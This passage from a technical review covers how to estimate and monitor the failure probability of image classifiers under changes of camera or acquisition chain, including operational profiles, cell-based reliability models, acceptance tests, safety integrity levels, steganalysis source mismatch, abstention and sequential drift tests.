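2. For a pair at distance t, the random transformations produce overlapping distributions of pictures. The chances of a correct answer on the two pictures can therefore differ by at most the total variation between these distributions, ψ(t).
3. Because ψ rises ever more slowly, its average over all pairs is at most ψ(ε). Accuracy cannot fall by more than that.

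For colour balance, the transformation multiplies each of the three colour channels by a power of 2, with a random exponent drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1. With σ = 10, one of the experimental settings, doubling one channel in every picture (ε = 1) can lower accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

Random factors large enough to give that guarantee often make one channel more than 100 times as bright as the others. The classifier then receives little more than a single channel and can make almost no use of colour. A simpler version keeps one channel at random and discards the others. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.1% for colour-balance changes of any size, and a version that rotates the hue at random reached 87.9% for any change of hue. Kumar and colleagues found that the certified accuracy was often higher than the measured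 accuracy of an unprotected network on recoloured pictures. For small shifts, it was close to the measured accuracy of a network trained on recoloured pictures, so these bounds are much tighter than the general ones.

These transformations cover only part of what a camera does, however. The proof requires that two changes in succession equal a single change of their combined size. The colour transformation rescales each picture so that no value exceeds the maximum, whereas a real sensor clips bright areas, and no later change of colour balance can restore the lost detail. Random sensor noise is not a fixed transformation either.

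These certificates are also unsuited to rare failures, because they add the possible loss of accuracy to the original failure probability. If the original probability is 10⁻⁶, the colour certificate can guarantee one below 2 × 10⁻⁶ only if ε is at most 0.000025, even with σ = 10. The only exception is a classifier whose output does not depend on the changed quantity, since ψ is then zero and the failure probability does not change.

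## From single inputs to acceptance of the whole system

A local failure probability describes only one scene, but deciding whether to accept a classifier requires an estimate over all the inputs it will meet. For this, the analyst needs the operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input in use. She can then test the estimate on labelled images from the acquisition chain used in deployment. Most of the experiments below add uniform noise around single inputs. One changes the operating conditions of a simulated robot, and another compares speech recordings from different sources, but none tests an image classifier under a real change of acquisition chain.

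### Adding up over kinds of input

Suppose inputs of kind i make up a share wᵢ of all inputs in use, and the classifier fails on a fraction pᵢ of them. With m kinds, the population failure probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_m p_m.

As an invented example, take a company that uses one classifier with three cameras.

| Deployment chain | Share of pictures | Failure probability | Contribution |
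|---|---|---|---|
| Standard camera | 70% | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
| Older camera | 25% | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| Night camera | 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| All three | 100% | | 0.0028 |

The night camera takes the fewest pictures but accounts for 89% of the failures. A classifier that never failed on the other two cameras would still have a failure probability of 0.0025. An error in the night camera's share of pictures distorts the total as much as an error in its failure probability. If it took 10% of the pictures and the standard camera 65%, the total failure probability would rise to 0.0053. Averaging the three failure probabilities without weighting them by the profile would give 0.017, six times the correct value.

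The same figures show how to divide the labeling among the cameras. If the analyst draws pictures at random from use, she needs about 35,000 labels to estimate the total with a relative error of 10%. If she instead samples each camera in proportion to wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), she needs about 8,400, and 42% of them come from the night camera. She does not know the pᵢ in advance, so she first has to estimate them from a small pilot sample.

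### The reliability assessment model

Earlier researchers also sampled operational data in ways that save labels, but they did not consider how a classifier behaves around each data point. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine the operational profile with local failure probabilities. Their running example is a classifier that sorts points in a square of side 1 into two classes. The method has four steps:

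1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. In the example, the smallest distance between data points with different labels is 0.004013, so Zhao and colleagues use cells of side 0.004, which gives 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate each cell's share of the profile. Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on every observed input and adds up the bumps. The height at the centre of a cell, times the cell's area, gives its share.
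3. Estimate the failure probability in each cell by drawing points uniformly from it and counting errors, or by splitting if errors are rare.
4. Multiply each cell's share by its failure probability and add the results.

The shares and the failure probabilities are both estimates. If their errors are all independent, the variance of the total is

Σ [pᵢ² Var(wᵢ) + wᵢ² Var(pᵢ) + Var(wᵢ) Var(pᵢ)].

Suppose the night camera's share and its failure probability are each 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the other figures are exact. The estimate of 0.0028 then has a variance of 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ and a standard deviation of 0.0007. Adding 1.96 standard deviations gives an upper bound of 0.0042 at 97.5% confidence.

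To count errors in a cell, the analyst must know its correct label. If all the labelled data in the cell share one label, she uses that label. If their labels differ, she assumes that the classifier always fails there. For an empty cell, Zhao and colleagues take the classifier's own most frequent answer as correct, assuming that it does better than random guessing in every cell. A classifier that gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell then appears to make no errors there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong. It is a particular problem for a new acquisition chain, whose pictures may fall mostly into cells that the training chain left empty.

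### Results on five datasets

Zhao and colleagues applied the model to the running example, to two other artificial datasets in two dimensions, and to MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Error on test data | Unweighted average over cells | Estimate with profile | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Artificial, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
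| Artificial, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.525% | 0.525% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% | not given |

In the running example, the operational profile raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49% because many inputs lie near the boundary between the classes, where most errors occur. On all three artificial datasets, however, the upper bound is below the error rate on test data. If the test data follow that profile, both figures are estimates of the same probability and should roughly agree. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifiers' robustness. The rule for empty cells may also contribute, since the gap is nearly tenfold for the sparse dataset and only 1.5-fold for the dense one.

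The upper bounds are also suspiciously close to the estimates. If 62,500 equally important cells each had an independent relative error of 100%, the errors would largely cancel and leave a relative error of 0.4% in the total. An unrepresentative dataset would distort many cells in the same direction, and those errors would not cancel. Zhao and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify in practice. The published results also label the spread a variance but use it as a standard deviation. If it were a variance, the bound for the running example would be 0.88%, still only half the test error.

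### Too many cells

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so dividing each pixel's range into just two parts would produce about 10²³⁶ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They used eight numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, divided this smaller space into cells, and checked only those with the largest shares of the profile. They estimated the failure probabilities by adding noise to full-size pictures from each cell and applying Webb and colleagues' splitting method. At the published speeds, the 170,000 MNIST cells would take about 20 hours and the 23,000 CIFAR-10 cells about 43 hours on a single processor.

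To be cautious, the analyst can count the unchecked cells as failures. But if the checked cells cover 99% of the profile, this adds 0.01 to the estimated failure probability, making it too high to support a claim of 0.001.

Dong, Huang and colleagues dealt with this differently in an extended version of the work, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). They choose k cells at random and divide the weighted sum of their failure probabilities by the sum of their weights:

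p ≈ (w₁p₁ + … + w_k p_k)/(w₁ + … + w_k).

The spread among the sampled cells then gives an upper bound. On MNIST, the bound was rather loose because the weights were so uneven that a few heavy cells largely determined the result.

Neither version measures how well a classifier will do with a particular camera, because the amount of noise depends on the distance between classes, not on any sensor. The extended version changes MNIST pixels by up to 0.3, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, and many cameras would add much less noise. The autoencoder causes a further problem because its reconstructions keep the main features of a picture and blur the rest, so they may lose the differences between two acquisition chains that affect the classifier's output. For a steganalysis detector, they would probably destroy the hidden message too.

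The choice of noise can also change which classifier looks better. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial examples lowered the estimated failure probability but raised the error on clean test images from 8.5% to 16.3%. If the deployment camera adds little noise, the network with the higher estimated failure probability may well be the better choice.

Dong and colleagues also applied the model to two vehicles. A simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, in a water tank. Adversarial training again improved the estimate. A real ground vehicle had to recognise five traffic signs. For this vehicle, adversarial training lowered the detector's mean average precision, a score with a maximum of 1, from 0.98 to 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the detector less reliable overall. In both studies, they compared the estimates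 with unweighted averages over cells, not with failures counted during missions. The studies show that the calculation is feasible for a robot's camera, but not that its result is accurate.

### Predicting performance under other conditions

O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, use a similar weighted sum to predict how a network will perform when operating conditions differ from test conditions. They call the probability of success ML Dependability, and separate harmful failures from harmless ones. If a thermal camera monitors machine bearings, for example, missing an overheated bearing could be harmful, while a false alarm might only waste an engineer's time.

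The analyst divides the possible conditions into regions and measures the failure rate in each. To predict performance elsewhere, she weights these rates by the regions' probabilities there. Suppose the company with three cameras opens a second site, where the cameras' shares are 40%, 40% and 20%. Without new tests, she can calculate that the predicted failure probability there is 0.0104, nearly four times that of the first site.

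O'Brien and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. The scenarios varied in the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the position of the goal. They divided these conditions into 1,000 regions and ran 100,000 scenarios spread evenly over them. The robot succeeded in 90.35%, failed harmlessly in 4.18% and hit the obstacle in 5.47%. They then predicted the rates of these outcomes for four new sets of conditions, such as slower obstacles with more distant goals. They ran 100,000 scenarios for each set, and all the predictions were within two percentage points of the observed rates.

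That is a good result for a success rate near 90%, but an error of two percentage points is 20 times as large as a failure probability of 0.001. Some of the error comes from variation in the failure rate within a region. One set of regions covers goals between 35 and 40 inches away, but the robot hit the obstacle only when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away. If goals at 39 inches become more common, the old average failure rate for such a region will be too low. Smaller regions would help, but each needs at least one test, and estimating its failure rate reliably takes many more.

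The method also requires that the measured conditions determine whether the network succeeds. O'Brien and colleagues say that this does not hold for images, and leave images to future work. Regions defined by brightness and ISO, for instance, have the same weakness as reweighting old test data by a few chain variables. An estimate based on them would have shown no change in the earlier iPad example, where only the software differed.

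### Testing the claim on deployment data

Labelled pictures from the deployment chain can test a claimed failure probability by the same rule as a simulation without failures. To support a claim that p is below 0.001 at 95% confidence, the number of independent pictures n must satisfy 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2.

The classifier must therefore get 2,995 pictures right without a single failure.

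Good classifiers often fail such a test. One with p = 0.0005, half the claimed limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. For a 95% chance, p must be about 0.000017. Allowing two failures in about 6,300 pictures supports the same claim and raises the first classifier's chance of passing to 39%. The analyst must choose the number of allowed failures in advance. If she repeats the original test with new pictures after each failed test, a classifier with p = 0.001 has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. She must also restart the test if the classifier is retrained, because the earlier successes belong to a different classifier.

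The test pictures must follow the operational profile. The classifier in the example has a true failure probability nearly three times the claimed limit. With all three cameras in their proper proportions, it would pass the 2,995-picture test about once in 4,700 attempts. Without the night camera, it would pass 36% of the time. Even a test in the right proportions provides little information about each camera. It would include about 150 night pictures, and 150 successes would show only that the failure probability at night is below about 2%.

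If the 2,995 pictures consist of 300 groups of ten nearly identical video frames, they are not independent and support a limit of only about 1%. Labels must also be very accurate. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to fail about three times in the test.

A small test can provide more information if it measures how close each input comes to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to forecast harmful outputs that are too rare to appear in a test. A language model can answer the same query in different ways, so each query has its own probability P of producing a particular harmful output, much as each scene has a local failure probability. Jones and colleagues convert P to the score −ln(−ln P), take the ten highest scores in the test, and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm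 of the fraction of queries that exceed it. Extending this line predicts the highest score among many more queries. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest P among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a normal curve fitted to all the scores. The method assumes that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the paper does not study mismatch. An analyst could use 1,000 scenes from a new camera to forecast the worst of 100,000 scenes from that camera, but scenes from the old camera would not support such a forecast.

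### Why simulation and field tests need each other

Simulation can produce a million night pictures, including rare combinations of blur and noise, but only under conditions the analyst thought to include. A field test also includes dirty lenses and faulty software updates at their real-world rates, but it may contain hardly any examples of each. Dong and colleagues consider simulation arguably necessary, as long as it is realistic enough, covers enough scenarios and is validated with at least some real-world testing.

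Field tests are most useful for checking a simulation where failures are common. If the simulation predicts a 5% failure probability for the night camera, 200 labelled night pictures should contain about ten failures. Twenty failures would be more than three standard deviations above that and strong evidence that the simulation is wrong. Checking a prediction of 0.0001 for the standard camera in the same way would take tens of thousands of pictures. The analyst can instead take pictures with that camera in poor light, where the simulation predicts frequent failures, and compare the results with the prediction. Agreement makes the simulation more credible in ordinary light too, although failures there may have other causes.

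The analyst can also use the field test to estimate how often real conditions fall outside the simulated range. This takes only camera settings and measurements of blur, noise and brightness, so the pictures don't need labels. She can then apply the worst-case bound from the previous section to the conditions the simulation leaves out.

### From a wrong answer to an accident

A misclassified picture may do no harm if another part of the system catches the error. Dong and colleagues therefore set the classifier's reliability target by working backwards from possible accidents. They use a hazard and operability study, in which a team considers each connection between components and asks what would happen if the data were late, missing or wrong. A wrong answer from the underwater vehicle's object detector, for example, could make the vehicle navigate erratically and come too close to a pipe.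 A fault tree then shows which combinations of component failures lead to that accident, and how likely each can be without the whole vehicle exceeding its limit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vehicle hits a pipe only if its classifier and its sonar both fail. The classifier fails 0.28% of the time and the sonar 1% of the time. If these failures are independent, both occur about three times in 100,000. But suppose the classifier has the failure probabilities of the three-camera example, with murky water in place of night. The water is then murky 5% of the time, and the classifier fails in 5% of those cases. Suppose also that the sonar fails only in murky water, where it fails 20% of the time. Even if the two fail independently within murky water, the probability that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0005, or 18 times as high. The fault tree therefore needs failure probabilities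 for each set of conditions, because the effect of this dependence can't be calculated from the overall averages.

Deciding on an acceptable accident rate is harder. Dong and colleagues list several principles from existing regulation. UK law requires some industries to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, and French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as a comparable existing one. For many machine-learning systems, they favour comparing performance with that of humans, but note that little may be known about how often divers make mistakes when inspecting underwater equipment.

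### Safety integrity levels

Many industries express such targets as safety integrity levels, which set approximate limits on failure rates. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compared the standards of the time with the performance of neural networks. For systems that operate only occasionally, the industrial standard IEC 61508 set limits of about 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 failures per use for levels 1 to 4. The classifier in the three-camera example, with 0.0028 failures per use, would meet the limit for level 2. A classifier that passed the 2,995-picture test would have evidence for level 3. In 2020, the best ImageNet classifiers failed more than once in 100 uses even on pictures from their training distribution, so they reached only level 1. These figures date from 2020, and approval today depends on the requirements currently in force.

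For systems in continuous use, the standards set hourly limits. Lohn's figures for aviation range from one failure in 1,000 hours for low-risk functions to one in a billion hours for the most critical. If every error counted as a failure, a classifier that processes ten pictures per second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet even the 1,000-hour limit. With a failure probability of 0.0028 per picture, it would make about 100 errors per hour. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) suggests measuring an algorithm's reliability by the number of times it runs, and a self-driving vehicle's by the miles it drives. To compare figures in different units, the analyst has to know how many pictures the system processes per hour and how many errors it can tolerate.

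A system might act only after five successive pictures give the same answer. If errors were independent, the probability of five errors in a row in the example would be 2 × 10⁻¹³. But five pictures taken within half a second share the same light, blur and camera settings, so the classifier may well get all of them wrong. The analyst should estimate the failure probability for whole sequences of pictures. Testing alone cannot support the strictest limits, since showing less than one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Lohn points out that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable components, but only with enough redundancy and independence.

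A calculated failure probability may not be enough to satisfy a standard. Lohn quotes a statement in the aviation software standard DO-178C that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". The automotive standard ISO 26262 assigns a safety integrity level by combining the severity of an accident, the driver's ability to control it and the likelihood of the situation. That likelihood plays much the same role as the operational profile.

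Lohn suggests a further kind of safety level for inputs that differ from the training data. Certifiers would estimate how often slight, moderate and severe differences occur in use, and set an acceptable failure rate for each. He applied ten kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and noise, to 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured the accuracy of five networks on them. Accuracy generally fell gradually as the damage increased, but the rate depended on the network and the kind of damage. He also cites published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser, which got 3.1% of words wrong in one set of read newspaper text and 21.6% in real noisy recordings. People got 5.0% and 11.8% wrong on the same recordings. If noisy recordings made up 10% of use, they would account for 44% of the recogniser's errors, which an acceptance test using only clean recordings would miss.

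## Lowering the failure probability and monitoring it in service

When the estimated failure probability is too high, an engineer can raise strength or reduce load. For a classifier, raising strength usually means training on images from many acquisition chains, real or simulated. To reduce the load, the analyst can identify the deployment chain and apply a classifier trained for it, or correct the images to resemble those from the training chain. Steganalysts have compared these strategies on images from real cameras and processing software. Most of the work on abstention and monitoring below concerns distribution changes in general, not camera changes specifically.

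### Strength or load

In the invented example, raising mean strength from 4 to 4.5 raises β from 3 to 3.5. Halving the load's standard deviation to 0.3 reduces the margin's variance to 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.73, so β = 3/√0.73 = 3.51. Either change lowers the failure probability from 0.00135 to about 0.0002. A perfect correction for a constant offset would remove the mean load of 1, raising β to 4 and lowering the failure probability to 0.00003.

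The tie between the first two remedies depends on the normal distribution. With the lognormal load, most failures come from exceptionally heavy loads, so halving the load's standard deviation lowers the failure probability from 0.0058 to 0.0003, while extra strength lowers it only to 0.0027.

### Training on a mixture or identifying the chain

Early comparisons favoured identifying the source of an image. In *Facing the Cover-Source Mismatch on JPHide using Training-Set Design*, Borghys, Bas and Bruyninckx (2018) first trained a classifier to recognise how software had processed an image, then trained a detector on images processed in the same way. Hidden messages in the images did not disturb the identification. The resulting detector did better than one trained on a mixture of sources and could come close to one trained on the right source.

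Giboulot and colleagues also found in 2020 that, with hand-designed image statistics, a detector trained on a mixture needed many more images to match one trained on the right source. But *Steganalysis with cover-source mismatch and a small learning database* reports that selecting features allowed a training set 100 times smaller than the previous best method needed.

Mixtures did much better in the 2022 experiments by Giboulot and colleagues, which used a neural network. Each mixture had 7,000 training images, no more than a single-source set, so each of the seven processing methods contributed only about 1,000. The table shows the mixture's mean extra error beside the earlier figures for training on one wrong source. All figures are in percentage points and, as before, exclude the harsh sharpening setting.

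| What changed | Trained on one wrong source | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, and ISO with it | 12.8 | 2.6 |
| ISO only | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Processing, four cameras | 23.0 | 2.3 |
| Processing, Nikon D610 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

The mixture's error was never more than 6 percentage points above the matched detector's. Perfect identification would add no error, since it would always select the matched detector, but mistakes can add a lot. On the iPad's Amaze images, the mixture had an error of 13.6%, compared with 10.2% for the matched detector and 42.6% for the bilinear one. The mixture therefore does better if more than about one in ten Amaze images is misidentified as bilinear. For bilinear images, the limit is about one in 14. Mallet and colleagues note that an analyst can at best estimate the source, with an accuracy that depends on the number and nature of the images available.

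These mixtures always included the source of the test images, so the results provide little evidence about a chain that is missing from the mixture. Giboulot and colleagues call for more study because processing in everyday use is so diverse.

### Simulating an unknown chain

Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026), in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, tested the strategies on unfamiliar chains. They collected pictures by three Flickr users, each with a different camera and unknown editing habits. They also introduced a third strategy, called TADA, which learns to imitate the unknown chain from 500 unlabelled pictures:

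1. Take raw photographs from another collection and fill in the missing colours.
2. Apply one small filter, which can blur or sharpen, and compress the result with the same JPEG rounding table as the unknown pictures.
3. Adjust the filter until the noise in the simulated pictures has nearly the same distribution, and the same covariances between neighbouring pixels, as the noise in the unknown ones. A penalty keeps the pictures realistic.
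4. Hide messages in half of the simulated pictures and train a detector on them.

Each strategy had 1,000 pairs of cover and stego images for training, and each detector was a simple logistic regression on hand-designed statistics. For the mixture, Abecidan and colleagues chose eight of 1,000 candidate sources using a method from *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis* (2022) for finding a small set of sources that together represent many others. The candidates for identification were the same eight sources. The table gives the extra error in percentage points. A detector trained on the right source had an error of only 1% to 3%.

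| Strategy | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the JPEG table only | 37 | 30 | 45 |
| Mixture of eight sources | 14 | 7 | 36 |
| Identify the source of each image | 27 | 0 | 35 |
| Choose the closest source for the whole set | 27 | 17 | 48 |
| Simulate the chain (TADA) | 7–9 | 6–9 | 24–27 |

The ranges for TADA cover three cases, in which none, half or all of the 500 pictures contained messages. Identification was perfect on the Nikon, presumably because one of the eight sources closely resembled it, but was much worse than the mixture on the Sony. The one-point difference on the Canon is too small to matter with 500 test pairs. At this training-set size, the choice between mixture and identification therefore depends on whether any candidate source is close to the deployment chain.

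TADA was the most consistent, but about a quarter of its decisions on the Canon were still wrong. Its single filter cannot imitate resizing or strongly non-linear processing, and it assumes that all the unknown pictures went through the same processing chain. In steganalysis, an analyst who knows the hiding method can create labelled examples at will, and TADA relies on this. For object recognition, she would have to start with labelled raw pictures and process them through the simulated chain.

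Correcting the pictures or the scores is simpler, but it can also remove real differences. The earlier detector has mean scores of 0 for covers and 2 for stego images, with a threshold of 1. Suppose a new chain adds 2 to every score. If half the images in both the old and new sets contain messages, the average score rises from 1 to 3, and subtracting the difference restores the original performance. If the new set contains only covers, its average is 2, so the analyst subtracts 1 instead of 2. The covers then have a mean score of 1, and half of them cause false alarms.

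### Declining to answer

A classifier can also abstain on doubtful inputs and leave them to a person. Suppose the classifier in the invented example has two classes and abstains whenever the higher score leads the other by less than 0.5. It then gives a wrong answer only when the margin is −0.5 or lower, which has a probability of Φ(−3.5), or 0.0002. This is the same improvement as the extra strength gives, but the classifier abstains on 0.6% of inputs. If the mean load rises to 2, wrong answers rise to 0.6% and abstentions to 6%. The failure probability can therefore rise even when the threshold stays the same, but a tenfold rise in abstentions is an obvious warning.

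*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) defines a stricter form of abstention. A reliable learner starts with a set of possible classification rules and keeps every rule that makes no mistakes on the training data. It guarantees its answer only in the agreement region, the set of inputs on which all the remaining rules agree. If the original set contains the true rule, that rule remains, so every guaranteed answer is correct.

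For example, suppose a part is defective when a measurement x exceeds an unknown threshold. The largest x among the good training parts is 0.9, and the smallest among the defective ones is 1.1. The threshold must lie between these values, so the learner abstains there, and its answers everywhere else are guaranteed to be correct. If x is standard normal in training, the learner abstains on 4.8% of parts. If the mean of x moves to 1 in use, it abstains on 8.0%, but all its answers on the other parts are still correct.

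The guarantee therefore remains true when the distribution of inputs changes, but it may apply more or less often. Balcan and colleagues' main result for such changes is a measure of how well the guarantee carries over from one distribution to another. They use it to bound the probability that an input falls in the reliable region for several cases, including linear classifiers whose inputs follow certain bell-shaped distributions.

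The guarantee fails if the new chain changes the relation between input and label, as with the replacement thermal camera. The choice of rules is also a problem for large networks. If the original set contains every possible rule, the remaining rules agree only on the training inputs, and the learner has to abstain on every new input.

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, instead score the robustness of each prediction. Their method applies to classifiers that fit a joint probability distribution to classes and features. They surround the fitted distribution with a set of similar distributions and enlarge the set until one of its members gives a different prediction. The robustness score is the size of the set at that point.

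One simple way to build such a set is to replace a fraction ε of the fitted distribution with any other distribution. Let d be the joint probability of the most likely class and the observed features, minus the joint probability of the second most likely class and the same features. The prediction can change once ε reaches d/(1 + d), so a prediction for a rare input can be far more fragile than one for a common input, even if the classifier is equally confident in both. Suppose a classifier gives its first choice a probability of 90% and its second 10% for each of two inputs. If the first input's combination of features occurs in 10% of cases, d = 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08, and the prediction can change once ε reaches 7.4%. If the second input's combination occurs in 0.1% of cases, the threshold is only 0.08%.

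In Detavernier and De Bock's experiments, robustness still indicated which predictions were reliable when training sets were small and the test distribution had shifted, while the usual uncertainty measures became less useful. Robustness also worked well without a shift. The experiments mainly used the naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent within each class, so they are weak evidence about image networks.

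Steganalysts, who detect messages hidden in images, have tried abstaining on images from sources that don't match the training data. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías (2023), in *Real-world actor-based image steganalysis via classifier inconsistency detection*, judge each person by all their images together and exclude anyone whose images differ too much from the training data. To detect such differences, the analyst hides an extra message in every image. One classifier separates images with no message from those with one, and another separates images with one message from those with two. If the first classifier finds no message in the original image, the second should find one in the altered copy, so a contradiction suggests a mismatch. Accuracy stayed above 80% even under severe mismatch. The method needs many images from each person, all from one source, and the analyst must have prepared for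 the hiding method used.

### Comparing incoming data with training data

*SafeML* is a method for monitoring a classifier without labels. It collects incoming inputs in a buffer and compares the distribution of each class with that in the training data. The system continues if the distance between the two distributions is small, and switches to another method or calls a human operator if it is large. The distance measures include the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves, and the Wasserstein distance.

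The method also converts the distances into accuracy estimates. These are the results on XOR, an artificial dataset in which no straight line can separate the two classes.

| Classifier | True accuracy | Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate | Wasserstein estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | 59% | 77% | 76% |
| Decision tree | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| Nearest neighbours | 99% | 93% | 96% |
| Support vector machine | 99% | 93% | 96% |
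| Random forest | 99.8% | 93% | 96% |

The accuracy estimates are slightly too low for the four good classifiers and much too high for the bad one, and overestimating accuracy is the dangerous error. A combination of the Wasserstein and Anderson–Darling distances estimated the linear discriminant's accuracy at 99%. On recorded network attacks, the distances varied considerably from one random split of the data to another. In all these tests, the training and test data were random parts of the same dataset, so the results don't show how well the distances track a loss of accuracy caused by a mismatch between training and deployment data.

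A distance between distributions can mislead because it does not depend on where failures occur. With a flat failure boundary, moving one variable by δ standard deviations towards failure lowers β by δ times the variable's share, which is its design-point coordinate divided by β. In the invented example, lowering β by 0.22 doubles the failure probability. The load's coordinate is 1.8, so its share is 1.8/3 = 0.6, and a shift of 0.37 standard deviations is enough. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for that shift is only 0.15. A variable with a share of 0.05 would have to move by 4.4 standard deviations to have the same effect, and the distance would then be 0.97. If the classifier does not use the variable, even a shift that large is harmless.

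Rare faults are even harder to detect. Suppose 1% of pictures start to have a fault that always makes the classifier fail. The failure probability rises from 0.00135 to 0.011, but the distance for any single variable is at most 0.01. Detecting a distance of 0.01 takes roughly 18,500 pictures, so it is better to keep counting the pictures that fall outside the simulated range, as in the field test.

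### Sequential tests

A monitor that repeats an ordinary statistical test every hour will eventually give a false alarm. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) describes a test that can run indefinitely. The analyst collects examples of normal data and of one or more alternatives, such as blurred or overexposed pictures, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. This classifier labels the condition of the chain, not the object in the picture. If the incoming data are normal, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most a chosen α. If the data come from one of the alternatives, the test eventually raises an alarm with probability 1.

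The test works like a series of bets against the data being normal. A simplified version with one alternative starts with a wealth of 1, multiplies it by 1.4 whenever the classifier labels a picture "faulty" and by 0.6 whenever it labels one "normal", and raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. If the classifier labels 20% of normal pictures "faulty", each bet on a normal picture multiplies the wealth by 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.76 on average. If it labels 70% of faulty pictures "faulty", the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6 = 0.082 per faulty picture, so the wealth reaches 100, the threshold for α = 1%, after about 56 faulty pictures.

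This design tolerates some mismatch between the training examples and the incoming data. If an ageing lens raises the share of normal pictures labelled "faulty" from 20% to 45%, the average multiplier is 0.96, which is below 1, so the 1% limit still holds. If the share rises above 50%, the limit no longer holds. Hsu and Shekhar prove a more general version, in which the mismatch the test can tolerate depends on how well the classifier separates the training distributions.

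They also use the test to detect a change that happens partway through the data. A single series of bets would respond slowly, because 100 normal pictures shrink the wealth so much that it would take about 415 faulty ones to bring it back to 1. One remedy is to start a new series with every picture and raise an alarm when any series reaches a threshold A. If the pictures are independent, the average time to a false alarm is at least A pictures. With A = 1,000,000, that is at least 28 hours at ten pictures per second, and the test detects the fault after about 170 pictures. The analyst should take the pictures far enough apart to keep them independent. The test may miss a fault that was not among the training examples if the classifier labels that fault "normal".

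### When to estimate again

The analyst should estimate the failure probability again before a new camera, software update or compression setting is used. An alarm without a known cause shows that the distribution has changed, but not that the failure probability has. The analyst should then fit the chain variables to recent pictures and recalculate the failure probability, reweighting earlier simulation runs where possible. Suppose the accepted limit in the invented example is 0.0027. If the mean load has risen from 1 to 1.1, the failure probability is 0.0019, so the classifier can stay in use and the recent pictures become the new reference. If the mean load has risen to 1.3, the failure probability is 0.0035, so the classifier needs one of the remedies above and then a new acceptance test.

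The alarm should be sensitive enough to detect a change that would exceed the limit. The lead of the highest score over the second highest is useful because it can be computed without labels and equals the margin whenever the classifier is right. In the example, about 180 pictures are enough to detect a fall of 0.22 in the average lead with 90% probability and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting the same change by counting errors would take about 9,000 labelled pictures.

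The lead can't reveal a change in the correct labels, because the pictures and scores remain the same. The analyst therefore needs to label a small sample at regular intervals. If a factory's new definition of a defect makes 5% of the classifier's answers wrong, a sample of 59 labelled pictures has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Even one error should prompt her to check the labels and definitions, since a classifier with a failure probability of 0.00135 would make an error in only 8% of such samples.
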